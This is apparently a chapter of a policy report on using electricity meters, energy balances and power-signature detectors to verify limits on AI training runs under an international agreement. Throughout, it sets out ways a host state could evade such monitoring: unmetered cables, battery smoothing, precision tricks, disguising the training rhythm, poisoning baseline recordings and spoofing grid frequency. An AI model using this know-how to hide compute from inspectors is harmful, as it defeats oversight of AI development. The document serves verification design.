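Inspectors would have little time to restore a missing meter at a large site. A data center with 200,000 of the same chips, ten times as many as at Parshall's site, could complete the 10^27 FLOP run in about 73 days, while the IAEA needed about six months to get its cameras back at Karaj.

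## Measuring all the electricity an AI data center uses

Before inspectors decide where to put meters in a data center, they need to know every way that electricity can enter, leave or be stored at the site. If they left a cable unmetered, nothing would alert them, because no seal would break and no data would stop arriving. By contrast, when the IAEA took down its cameras in Iran in 2022, it knew which instruments it had lost.

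### From the grid to the chips

A data center that uses 100 megawatts usually takes its power from transmission lines, which run at 115,000 volts or more. Parshall puts the typical American feeder, a line that supplies a few neighborhoods, at about 6 megawatts, so a site this large would need about 17 feeders.

A substation at the edge of the site reduces the voltage to between 4,000 and 35,000 volts, and cables carry the power to the buildings. Transformers there lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. The power then passes through battery-backed supplies, which keep the servers running during an interruption, and through distribution units that divide it among the racks. Power supplies in the racks convert it to direct current, and circuits beside each chip lower the voltage to about one volt. Other circuits branch off along the way to supply pumps, fans and chillers.

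Delivering the same power at a lower voltage requires more current. At 115,000 volts, 100 megawatts needs about 500 amperes in each of three conductors. At 480 volts, it needs about 120,000 amperes per phase, which engineers divide among hundreds of cables. Inspectors who want to measure the whole site with a few meters should therefore install them on the high-voltage side.

Large data centers often have more than one grid connection, so a fault on one line does not stop the servers. Inspectors would need a meter on each line, including any standby line that normally carries no power. The meter on a standby line would need its own battery to keep recording while the line is dead.

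A meter on the grid connection does not measure electricity produced inside the site, so each generator needs a meter too. Parshall counts about fifty American industrial sites that use enough power to hide a 32-megawatt cluster, and about half of them generate their own electricity. Most data centers have emergency diesel generators. Running 10 megawatts of them for a day would burn roughly 60,000 liters of fuel, or about two tanker trucks, so inspectors could check the generators' meters against fuel deliveries. A gas turbine fed by a pipeline needs no deliveries, but inspectors could meter the gas.

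Batteries need meters that record charging and discharging separately. Cables that carry power out of the site, whether to the grid or to a neighboring factory, need meters that record the flow in each direction. Exports are subtracted from imports to calculate the data center's use, so a host that overstated exports by 10 megawatts would hide as much consumption as one that understated imports by the same amount.

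### How a meter arrives at its figure

Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current. In an ordinary alternating supply, both reverse direction and back 50 or 60 times a second. A digital meter therefore samples them thousands of times a second, multiplies each pair of samples and averages the products:

P = average of v(t) × i(t)

The meter multiplies voltage by current for each of the three conductors, called phases, and adds the results to get total power. It then multiplies power by time to get energy. Each voltage sample has to be paired with a current sample taken at the same moment, because the two can peak at different times. In many motors the current peaks slightly later than the voltage, so the real power is lower than the product of separate voltage and current readings.

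Connecting a meter directly to a high-voltage line would destroy its electronics, so instrument transformers scale down the voltage and current. Parshall cites an example from the manufacturer ABB of a 13,200-volt feeder with a maximum load of 330 amperes. Its current transformer reduces 400 amperes to 5, a ratio of 80 to 1. The voltage on each phase is about 7,600 volts. If a voltage transformer reduces that by 60 to 1, the meter receives about 127 volts and 4.1 amperes at maximum load, or 523 watts. The meter multiplies this by 80 and by 60 to get 2.5 megawatts for one phase, and the three phases together carry 7.5 megawatts.

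This last step relies on ratios that someone has entered into the meter. If the current transformer's real ratio were 160 to 1, the meter would report half the true power, and the digital signature on its reading would still be valid. A fault in the wires between the transformers and the meter could also make the reading wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to test the transformers and then seal them, along with their wires and terminals, just as the IAEA protects the cables that carry unsigned signals from its sensors.

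A current transformer's rating also affects accuracy. The feeder in ABB's example has a protective relay, a device that cuts the power during a fault. The relay can misread the current by 0.2 percent of the transformer's full 400-ampere rating, whatever the actual current. That is 0.8 amperes, or about 6 kilowatts on one phase. The error is 0.24 percent of the reading at 330 amperes, but 2.4 percent at 33 amperes. With a 1,200-ampere transformer, it would be about 18 kilowatts. Billing meters are more accurate than relays, but inspectors should still choose transformers that suit the site's normal load.

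### The energy balance

Energy does not disappear, so everything that enters a site must leave it, stay in storage or go to some use inside. Over any period:

grid imports + on-site generation − exports − growth in storage = computing + cooling + losses + unexplained remainder

Losses here are the heat given off by transformers, cables and power supplies. The meters already described measure the left side, but the right side needs more meters inside the buildings, many of which would belong to the operator.

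Suppose that in one day a site imports 2,180 megawatt-hours, generates 250, exports 20 and ends with 10 more in its batteries. It has used 2,400 megawatt-hours, an average of 100 megawatts. If the servers used 1,500, cooling used 720 and known losses were 144, then 36 megawatt-hours remain unexplained, an average of 1.5 megawatts, which is enough for several hundred chips.

Before accusing anyone, inspectors would have to work out how large a remainder measurement errors alone could produce. Suppose the supply figure is accurate to 0.35 percent, the server figure to 1 percent, the cooling figure to 2 percent and the estimate of losses to 10 percent. If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 27 megawatt-hours. A remainder of 36 megawatt-hours is therefore a little high but not suspicious on its own. Even perfect supply meters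 would reduce the combined error only from 27 to 25 megawatt-hours, because most of it comes from the measurements inside the buildings.

Cooling needs its own meters because inspectors cannot estimate it reliably. Parshall reports that cooling adds 30 to 110 percent to the power the servers use, which is 19 to 69 megawatts for servers drawing 62.5 megawatts. An operator with an efficient cooling system could report many megawatts of computing as cooling, and an inspector who relied on typical figures would have no grounds to object.

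Nuclear inspectors have long used a similar balance. The US Department of Energy defines "material unaccounted for" as:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the amount of material at the start of a period, X is what the facility gained, Y is what it lost or sent away, and PE is the amount at the end. The same formula gives the unexplained remainder in a data center. PB and PE are then the energy stored in batteries at the start and end of the period, X is imports plus generation, and Y is exports plus all known uses.

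The department distinguishes between material that inspectors can count and material they have to measure in bulk. If a store should contain 200 sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and a missing assembly suggests something is wrong. At a plant that handles powder or liquid, inspectors expect some discrepancy because no scale is perfect, so they compare MUF with the combined uncertainty of the measurements. In a data center, electricity has to be measured in bulk, but chips can be counted. If the energy balance left a suspicious amount of electricity unaccounted for, inspectors could count the chips.

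When its seals or cameras raise doubts, the IAEA settles them by checking the nuclear material itself. Data center inspectors could check equipment the same way, and might find an unlisted cooling pump, but they could not check electricity the site had already used.

A sudden change in the remainder is easier to interpret than its size. Parshall examined readings from two meters, one on each side of a transformer at the California Institute of Technology. Each was rated as accurate to 0.5 percent, but they agreed to within about 0.02 percent of the load. Both could still be wrong, but if they started to disagree, inspectors would have reason to suspect a new load between them. On the same campus, the remainder normally varied by 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts, so a new load of 26 kilowatts, about what 16 chips need, would have stood out even during the day. The remainder at a 100-megawatt site would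 probably vary much more.

The balance has a serious weakness, however, because it cannot detect electricity from a separate cable that supplies only undeclared servers. Neither side of the equation includes that electricity, so the two sides still match. Nuclear accounting likewise cannot detect the loss of material that was never recorded.

Inspectors would have to look for such a cable in other ways. They could trace every line from the substation, compare the wiring with the site's electrical plans, and check the boundary for buried cables. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, treats physical security as a precondition for monitoring AI chips and calls for guards and inspections to confirm that inspectors' devices are correctly wired. The cooling system's electricity use, like the heat in its water, could also reveal a hidden supply. In the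 example above, undeclared servers that drew 6 megawatts and shared the cooling system would raise its electricity use by about 3 megawatts, or a tenth, while the declared servers' consumption stayed the same.

### Why a missing meter matters more than an inaccurate one

How much a measuring error matters depends on how many chips it could hide. Parshall's figures for servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, come to 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. A 100-megawatt site can run 50,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each.

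Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, give a current figure for speed. The team, from Nvidia, trained a very large language model on 12,288 GB300 chips at 1.3 × 10^19 useful operations a second, counting only the operations that the model itself requires. This is 1.06 × 10^15 per chip. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the whole site could therefore perform:

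50,000 × 1.06 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 4.1 × 10^26 operations

Now suppose that the meter, the current transformers and the voltage transformers each have an error of 0.2 percent. If the errors are independent, they combine to √3 × 0.2, or about 0.35 percent. On 100 megawatts this is 346 kilowatts. An unmetered 10-megawatt cable would hide far more:

| | Power | Chips | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
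| Whole site | 100 MW | 50,000 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| Combined measuring error | 0.35 MW | 173 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| One unmetered cable | 10 MW | 5,000 | 4.1 × 10^25 |

The unmetered cable could supply 29 times as many chips as the 173 that measuring error could hide. Kimpson and colleagues note that a US executive order, since rescinded, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The whole site could reach this threshold in 22 days, the chips on the unmetered cable in about seven months, and the 173 chips in about 17 years. Inspectors with a limited budget should therefore find every supply before buying better meters.

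Accuracy still matters because constant errors add up, as they do in plutonium measurements. If each 15-minute reading had a random error of about 0.35 percent, the error in the 90-day total would be equivalent to only about two chips. With a constant error of the same size, 173 chips could run unnoticed for all 90 days. If the errors of all three instruments were in the same direction, they would add up to 0.6 percent, or 300 chips.

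Using more meters makes the total more accurate only if their errors differ. If four equal cables supplied the site, each with its own independent instruments, the error in the total would fall by half, but if every transformer came from a batch with the same defect, the error would not fall at all. Regular checks with a more accurate portable meter could reveal such a defect.

The figures for computing are less certain than those for electricity. Fan and colleagues measured speed in a demonstration by expert engineers, but a real training run loses time to failures and restarts. The power figures come from equipment ratings and Parshall's assumptions about typical load and cooling, not from the system Fan and colleagues used. These uncertainties affect all three rows of the table equally, so they do not change the comparison between the cable and the measuring error.

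### From energy to computation

The energy an operation uses can vary widely even on a single chip. When Kimpson and colleagues tested Nvidia's A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying zeros in an 8-bit format to 19.5 picojoules for an operation in a 32-bit format. The highest figure was about 25 times the lowest.

The number format alone made a 13.5-fold difference. The values being multiplied made a nearly twofold difference, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. Where the chip stored the numbers hardly mattered in this test. The chip's voltage, which rises with its clock speed, might add another factor of 1.5, but the team could not control the voltage and took this figure from earlier research. The operator can choose all of these, and a meter on the power supply cannot distinguish between them.

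An operator can use this to hide work. Suppose it declares a certain number of 16-bit operations, which cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each. Inspectors have to accept any energy total up to the higher figure. The operator can do the declared work at the lower one and spend the difference on something else:

largest hidden work = (declared operations × (highest cost − lowest cost) + spare overhead energy) / lowest cost of a hidden operation

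Kimpson and colleagues found that a hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. The energy saved on each declared operation would then be enough for about two hidden ones. The spare overhead is the power that inspectors must allow for idling, which varied by about 41 watts per chip. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, and the hidden work can exceed the chip's whole capacity for the declared format, because the A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

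This worst case overstates the danger in one respect, because multiplying zeros does no useful work. When the team ran part of a real language model, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, five times as much. That reduces the useful work an operator could hide. But inspectors would also have to re-run the declared work at the clock speed the operator used, and Kimpson and colleagues say nobody can yet check a chip's clock speed from outside. Without that check, re-running the work would be hardly better than using the meter alone.

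The team also considers the case where inspectors know that any hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as the team expects a large training run to do. The hidden work could then be at most 0.66 of the declared machines' capacity. The 16-bit assumption is weaker for newer chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, reports training a large language model in 8-bit formats.

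That report also shows how much the conversion changes between chip generations. The same model trained at 368 trillion operations a second on each H100 and 1,048 trillion on each GB200. On Parshall's power figures, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 62,500 H100s or 52,000 GB200s. In 90 days the H100s could perform 1.8 × 10^26 operations and the GB200s 4.2 × 10^26. If the operator replaced the H100s with GB200s, the site could do more than twice as much computing with no change in the meter readings. To notice the swap, inspectors would need an up-to-date inventory of the chips.

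Software also affects the conversion between computation and energy. Fan and colleagues trained three models 5 to 55 percent faster than an existing program did on the same chips. An allowance inspectors had calculated from the old program would then be too generous or too strict, depending on how much more power the chips used. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) criticizes conversions that rely on theoretical efficiency instead of measured power. An inspectorate would do better to measure typical programs on each type of chip and repeat the measurements as software improved.

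Even an exact count of operations would not by itself show whether a site was training a new model or serving users. Both consist largely of the same kind of arithmetic, and a site could use 2,400 megawatt-hours a day on either. Cankaya expects that knowing total operations, or the share devoted to training, would be of little help in checking compliance with most rules a future agreement might contain, such as a ban on using unapproved models. A meter could therefore support a limit on the size of training runs, but it could not be used to enforce rules about what an AI system is for.

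### Recognizing training from changes in power

Moment-to-moment changes in power use may distinguish training from serving users, which total energy does not. The chips in a training run work through a batch of data, then pause to exchange results before starting the next. Their power use rises and falls together about once a second, and can drop by around 30 percent during the exchange. Chips that serve users do not rise and fall together in this way, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

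The average level of power is a less reliable clue to whether a data center is training models or serving users. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training peaked within about 3 percent of the maximum power rating, while serving users left about 21 percent of it unused. But an operator could hide this difference by slowing down its training or giving its other chips more work.

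Four studies tested whether inspectors could recognize training from such readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the cables feeding a single H200 chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but compared the chip's current with recordings of its declared work. Kimpson and colleagues (2026) simulated a meter for a whole facility.

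| Study | Source of readings | Readings per second | Overall result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip | 1 | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 10 million | 97% classified correctly | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added test |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | 20 | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected | 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day |
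| Kimpson | Probe on one chip | 200,000 | At least 99.9% of training periods detected | At least 99.9% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different programs, disguises and lengths of recording. The simulated meter is the closest to what inspectors could install at a grid connection. Its minimum rate of two readings a second was enough only if each reading covered no more than half a second. When it averaged over a full second, detection fell from 94 to 32 percent, because each reading included both a high and a low phase. Parshall notes that American smart meters typically record every 15 minutes or every hour, far too slowly to show this rhythm.

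Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways for an operator to disguise the rhythm. Only one, varying the amount of work between exchanges by a large factor, worked well against their detector. The best version hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods. It did not slow the chips down, but the model learned less efficiently. In a small test, training an equally good model took 93 percent more computation. That figure might be different at the scale of a leading AI system.

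Innocent activity can also have a regular rhythm. Servers that only read users' prompts and large batches of automated tests may both produce one, and the power controls on an A100 cause a slow oscillation. In the simulations, the threshold for a single five-minute period gave a false alarm rate of 1 percent, or about three a day at an honest site. The team therefore combined evidence from many periods and reduced the rate to about 0.1 percent per day-long run.

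A large battery could defeat this method by discharging when the chips needed more power and recharging when they needed less, so that the grid meter showed a steady load. An operator might have a legitimate reason to install one, because grid companies also want data centers to smooth out these swings. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting another meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, since it would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. Either meter would work only if inspectors knew the battery was there.

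Readings taken beside a chip are more informative. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training was easiest to recognize when the system updated its internal numbers after processing a batch. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's power briefly dips. Serving users involves no such update. The disguise that was hardest to detect alternated ordinary service with low-rank adaptation, a technique that trains only a small addition to a model and so needs a much shorter update. A test for the dip caught nearly all of these cases. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. They also found that far fewer readings would be enough, since accuracy barely changed at about 39,000 a second.

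Rahman and Tajdari needed only one reading a second and no new sensors, but the operator's own software reads the chips' counters, so their method depends on hardware that would prevent the operator from altering the results. Using the inspectors' own probes avoids this problem, but somebody would have to install and guard one on each chip or group of chips.

In Kimpson's method, inspectors take readings from the chip while it does the operator's declared work, and a program raises an alarm if later readings look different. Inspectors therefore don't have to guess how an operator might cheat. In a test that mixed 188 periods of training into ordinary service, the program detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is acceptable for one chip, but at the same rate a site with 50,000 chips would have more than 5,000 false alarms an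 hour. Inspectors would have to monitor a sample of the chips or require stronger evidence before acting.

The recordings are a weak point. When Kimpson left idle periods out of them, the program raised the alarm almost continuously when the chips were idle, which inspectors would at least notice. Corrupting the recordings was worse. Adding about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the program miss one kind of hidden training entirely, without raising any alarm on honest work. The operator runs the chips while inspectors make these recordings, so inspectors would need another way to confirm what the chips were doing.

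The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also favors recording sample workloads, but the *Summary* of its verification research warns that indirect methods are hard to protect against deliberate cheating. The experiments support this caution, since none of them tested a real cluster with an external meter. The experiments by Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson each used a single chip. The facility study used a simulation, and its model of serving users has not been checked against real measurements.

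### What the readings could reveal about private work

Readings detailed enough to identify training can also expose information an operator has a right to keep secret. *Energon* (2025) used the power and temperature of Nvidia chips to identify which family of language or image models they were running, and was right more than 89 percent of the time. It also correctly identified details of the models' design, such as the number of layers, in every test. The attacker needed only an ordinary user account on the same machine, not physical access.

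Gargiulo and Kulp list experiments that went further, using physical signals to recover a model's structure and even its weights, the internal numbers that take a developer months of training to produce. In some, researchers also reconstructed users' text by working out which parts of a model had processed it. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that power readings contain information about both the model and the data it is processing.

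*Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, a 2025 survey, found that even the coarse power readings many chips make available to software can leak useful information, so slow readings are not automatically safe. But these readings come from individual processors. At a grid connection, the signals of thousands of chips overlap, and the power supplies and batteries in between smooth out rapid changes, so an attacker would find it much harder to recover weights or users' text there.

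Even a facility meter that took two readings a second could reveal when a training run began, when it failed and how long each training step took. The length of a step depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each batch and how the chips are connected, so a rival could combine step times with other intelligence to estimate what the developer was building. The inspectors' device could take frequent readings but report only a pass-or-fail result or a daily total, if the agreement limited it to that.

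A meter that recorded only 15-minute totals would not capture the length of each step. The host would reveal much less about its models, but the inspectors could no longer use the meter to tell training from serving users.

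## What an agreement on meters would have to say where the state runs the grid

Two governments that agreed to meter each other's data centers would have to write down how often the meters report, who may open them and what happens when one stops working. Earlier arrangements dealt with such questions in different ways:

| | Votkinsk | Sandia's seismic station | IAEA unattended monitors | Shared instruments at Rokkasho | Iran |
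|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the instrument | American companies and Sandia | Sandia | The IAEA and its suppliers | The plant's operator or the inspectors | The IAEA and its suppliers |
| Who could examine it | The Soviets, from delivery onward | No foreign host ever received one | Independent experts; operators could check safety | Independent experts; operators only with inspectors present | Iran, but only a sample camera, after an act of sabotage |
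| Who held the keys | Nobody, because the two sides put off authentication | The inspectorate, which could release each key after use | The IAEA or the device itself | The inspectors | Not public; both sides sealed the stored recordings |
| What data came out | Signed printouts for both governments | Readable ground motion with a signature | Encrypted data, mostly for the IAEA alone | Some shared data, after the operator's declaration | From February 2021, recordings that stayed in Iran |
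| What happened on failure | Measurement by hand, or no scan after four hours | Gaps in the message numbers would show | Back-up parts, then fresh measurements | Repairs by the inspectors' staff | Gaps that inspectors could not close |
| How it ended | Inspection rights expired in 2001 and 2009 | The talks ended without a treaty | Still running | Still in place | Iran had the extra instruments removed in 2022 |

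No state in these cases hosted a rival government's instrument without inspectors beside it, so an agreement on meters would have to combine terms from several cases. The terms suggested below are inferences from the cases, except where a named source proposed them.

### What the host lets in

The agreement should list the metering equipment by maker and model, as the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* did for Votkinsk. The list would also need a cryptographic hash of the approved software, because two meters that look identical can run different programs.

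The agreement should also include the devices that authenticate the data. The INF negotiators left those for later, but the US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists data authentication devices and gate seals among the equipment for a plant's road exits.

The host should receive spare meters that it may take apart, as the Soviets did with neutron detectors and as Baker and colleagues propose for sensors in data centers. Suppose the inspectorate delivers 12 identical meters and the host picks six at random to dismantle. If three of the 12 had hidden functions, the host would have a ten-in-eleven chance of finding at least one. If only one did, the chance would be one in two. The host could also assign the remaining six to data centers, so the inspectorate could not aim an altered meter at a particular site.

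The host could use the spares to practice cheating. Cankaya points out that a cheater can secretly test attacks on replicas and use only those that work reliably, but would still have to defeat every layer of protection at each attempt. Cankaya therefore assumes that seals are backed by continuous monitoring of who enters a data center and which devices they touch.

The INF Treaty let inspectors install their own back-up power, and an agreement on meters should too. If a meter and its signing device together drew 2 watts, running them for 30 days would take 1.4 kilowatt-hours, about what two car batteries hold. That would be enough for most power failures, but it would run out if the host cut the supply and kept inspectors away for months.

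### What the host lets out

The meter should sign its data and send it in a form the host can read, as in Sandia's design. The host would enter its own daily figure before seeing the meter's, as operators do with the IAEA's shared instruments.

The agreement also needs to limit how often the meter reports, because readings every half second can reveal a training run, while 15-minute totals reveal little about the operator's work. Harack and colleagues call this problem the "transparency-security tradeoff", in which states believe that the openness needed to show compliance makes them less secure. The closest precedent is the Votkinsk X-ray machine, which could image only part of one rocket stage, at an agreed resolution.

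Cankaya proposes a way to monitor network traffic that could ease this choice. Devices on the cables between AI servers would record what the servers send. The host would keep the records, and the inspectorate would receive only signed digests of them. Later the inspectorate would choose some records at random, and the host would have to enter them into a secure computer that reported only the type of result agreed in advance.

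A meter could work the same way. It would take two readings a second and give them to the host to store, while the inspectorate would receive 15-minute totals and a digest of each hour's readings. A year of readings would be about 63 million numbers, or half a gigabyte. If the inspectors asked about 3 p.m. on May 6, the host would have to produce that hour's readings, and if any number had been altered, the readings would no longer match the digest. The secure computer would then report only whether the readings looked like training. The two sides would still have to agree on that computer and its program, which would be harder than agreeing on a meter.

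### When a meter stops

The INF negotiators wrote two different rules for broken equipment. At the Votkinsk gate, inspectors could measure a vehicle by hand if their sensors failed. At ordinary inspections of missile bases, if inspectors forgot their scales or tape measures, or if these failed through no fault of the host, the Memorandum did not require the host to show by other means that a large container held no banned missile.

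The rule for missile bases would be dangerous for meters, because a host would gain from any failure it could make look accidental. An agreement should provide a fallback for each stage of a breakdown. If one of two meters on a cable failed behind an intact seal, the inspectors would rely on the other until their next visit. If both stopped, the inspectorate could send a team within three days to measure the cable with a portable meter and count the chips. In three days, a site with 200,000 H100s could complete about 4 percent of a 10^27 FLOP run.

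The agreement should also specify how much electricity to count for the missing period. If the host caused the failure, or someone broke the seal, inspectors could assume that the site ran at full power. For a 100-megawatt site that normally averages 70 megawatts, they would count five days without meters as 12,000 megawatt-hours instead of 8,400, which would give the host a reason to restore the meters quickly. If the equipment wore out, the inspectorate could accept the utility's figure for a few days without penalty, much as the Americans bore the cost of an ordinary breakdown at Votkinsk.

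Each side would then have a reason to blame the other for a failure, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. The system no longer deters cheating if a cheat can pass off anomalies as malfunctions. But the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. Cankaya suggests testing the equipment beforehand to learn its typical false alarms, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

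For a meter, those checks might start with the seal, the meter's own log and the camera pictures, and end with dismantling the meter in front of both sides. The cause might still be unknown after that, so the agreement would need to say how much power to count in such cases. Counting full power would favor the inspectorate, while counting normal use would favor the host.

### When the site changes

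A host should give notice of any new power line and keep it switched off until inspectors have fitted and sealed a meter. Votkinsk is a close precedent. The Soviets had closed one of the plant's exits, and the Memorandum listed in advance the scales, cameras, sensors and gates that the Americans would install if the Soviets reopened it or opened a new one. The two governments would therefore not have to negotiate about equipment while vehicles were already leaving.

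Inspectors at Votkinsk could also check that the Soviets did not alter or repair the fence without agreement. The equivalent at a data center would be a right to compare the substation and cable routes with agreed drawings.

Some changes are temporary. Railcars at Votkinsk sometimes had to leave through the gate just to turn around. The Memorandum let a railcar do this without a full inspection if the Soviets gave 30 minutes' notice, two inspectors stayed with it, and nobody unloaded anything. A grid company might similarly need to route power around a meter while it replaced a transformer. Inspectors could allow this if they were present and put a portable meter on the temporary cable.

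The 1990 dispute over the X-ray machine shows that an agreement also has to define when a new instrument is ready for use. The Memorandum came closer to this for a machine the Soviets might have installed at Magna. They would have had to explain which features stopped it from imaging forbidden parts of a missile, how it stored data and how it protected people from radiation. The two sides would have had nine months to agree on how to use it. Installation was to begin as soon as these conditions were met and the building was finished. An agreement on meters could add an acceptance test that either side could run, and a date after which a meter that had passed would count as ready.

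A standing commission would handle problems the drafters had not foreseen. It could approve small changes quickly and keep experts from both sides in contact. The INF Treaty's commission could not impose a decision, and a commission of two rival states probably could not either, so the agreement should say what happens during a dispute. The simplest rule would be that the meters keep running and the host keeps forwarding their data until the commission agrees on something else.

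### What the host still controls through the grid

An inspectorate with its own meter does not have to trust the utility's bills. Cankaya's worst case is a government and all its domestic companies working together to deceive inspectors. Where the state runs the grid, one ministry could arrange this without persuading a private company. The host would still have four kinds of influence over the inspectorate's meter.

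A state that runs the grid could cause power failures or report ones that never happened. A battery would keep the meter running during a failure, and the meter would record when the voltage disappeared. In a real failure, the servers should stop or the generators should start. If a 100-megawatt site claimed to have run on diesel for six hours, it would have burned about 150,000 liters, or five tanker trucks of fuel, and inspectors could check the tanks and the generators' meters. If the servers had kept working without grid power and no fuel was missing, they must have had another supply.

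The host also controls new connections. In a country with private utilities, a hidden line might leave traces in contracts, planning applications or a competitor's complaint. A state grid company can keep its paperwork secret, so a duty to report new lines is useful only to the extent that inspectors can find unreported ones. They would need the right to walk the boundary and enter the substation at short notice. Harack and colleagues suggest that states can also use their own means, such as satellite pictures, to learn the broad outline of a rival's power investments.

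Maintenance access could cause the most frequent trouble. The transformers that scale down current and voltage for a meter may sit inside high-voltage equipment, and inspectors cannot touch them until the grid company's staff have switched off the line. A host could delay an inspection by saying, perhaps truthfully, that the grid was under strain that week. The Soviets blocked the X-ray machine in much the same way, by not moving a railcar. The agreement should fix dates for switching off each line, perhaps twice a year, and let inspectors visit the meter's low-voltage cabinet at any time.

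The host may also control the legal calibration of meters. Many countries require an official body to approve and test the meters used for billing. A host could cite such a law to demand that its own technicians open or adjust the inspectorate's meter. Because nobody would use that meter for billing, the agreement could exempt it from these laws but not from electrical safety rules. The two sides could instead test it together, each with its own reference instrument, as the INF Treaty's inspectors and hosts could weigh a missile on two load cells at once.

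The parties would also have to agree on how large a difference to tolerate. The INF Treaty allowed weights and lengths measured at ordinary inspections to differ from the declared figures by up to 3 percent. On a 100-megawatt site, 3 percent is 3 megawatts, enough to power 1,500 chips, so a limit for meters would have to be several times tighter.

### Checking a reading against the grid's frequency

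The grid could help inspectors check when the meter recorded its data. Its alternating current has a nominal frequency of 50 or 60 cycles a second, but this varies by a few hundredths of a cycle as supply and demand change. Generators on the same network turn in step, so the frequency rises and falls almost identically everywhere on it. Forensic analysts use this variation to date sound recordings, which often pick up a hum from the mains.

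Inspectors could check a meter by having it record the grid's frequency along with the power. The inspectorate would make its own recording from a wall socket in its embassy or, if the network crossed a border, in a neighboring country. Suppose the meter's data for 2 p.m. on Tuesday showed 49.98 cycles a second, then 50.01, then 49.97. If the inspectorate's recording showed a different pattern at that time, the meter's clock might be wrong, or someone might have connected the meter to an artificial supply. None of the historical agreements included such a check.

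Frequency can also show which network a meter is on. The contiguous United States has three main networks, so inspectors could tell a meter in Texas from one in California or Virginia, but probably not one in Dallas from one in Houston. Small differences in timing between places on a network could narrow the location further, but inspectors would need very precise clocks and several recording points to use them. The host could also change the pattern by switching lines.

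A capable host could defeat the frequency check. It could take the meter off the data center's cable and feed it from an electronic supply that copied the live grid frequency, so the readings would still match. It could also leave the voltage connection alone and falsify only the current. The check would catch a replayed recording but not a live imitation or an unmetered cable, and it would be useless at a site that ran entirely on its own generators.

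A host might object even to frequency data. When many chips pause at once, the drop in load slightly shifts the timing of the voltage at the site. On some connections, a swing of 30 megawatts might shift it by about one degree of a cycle. A one-second reading would show this as a change of 0.003 cycles a second, which might be enough to reveal the rhythm of a training run. Averaging over ten seconds would reduce the change to a tenth of that and preserve the slower variation needed to date the data. Such averages would be easy to add to a meter's signed data, but inspectors should not rely on them for much.

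### Where computing differs from missiles and uranium

Votkinsk was one plant with one gate, and each missile left it as a single object, whereas an operator can divide a computation among several buildings. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart expect a state breaking a ban on large training runs to try this, perhaps with clusters of around 5,000 chips.

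At 2 kilowatts per chip, a cluster of 5,000 chips needs 10 megawatts, so ten such clusters would use as much power as one 100-megawatt site. A state could easily evade a limit on each site by splitting its chips among smaller sites. The agreement would therefore need to limit the total across all declared sites. Meters are well suited to this because energy readings from different sites can be added together.

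The total still could not show whether the sites were working on one model or ten. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves, but their link to the outside would be just fast enough to send text to users and too slow to share the updates that training requires. Inspectors would then have to check the network cables as well as the power cables.

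Covering more sites also costs more. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification equipment if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Meters on the main supply should easily meet that standard, but guards and short-notice inspections might not.

Commercial secrets are a harder problem than they were at Votkinsk, where the secrets belonged to the Soviet state, which could decide what to reveal. In a data center they belong to the operator, to the companies that rent its chips and to their customers, some of them in other countries. Under Cankaya's design, confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. A host could also require each inspection team to include people of different backgrounds who would watch one another. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centers away from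 sensitive sites where possible, which would reduce what visiting inspectors could see.

Inspectors cannot estimate computation from electricity use without a list of the chips, and companies may resist providing one. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines whether each of 24 IAEA tools could work for AI. Krawec suggests that operators could submit confidential hardware inventories, much as states report their nuclear material, but rates the feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand them. Meters would face the same obstacle. Two governments could start with a bilateral agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, but each would then have to compel its own companies to take part.

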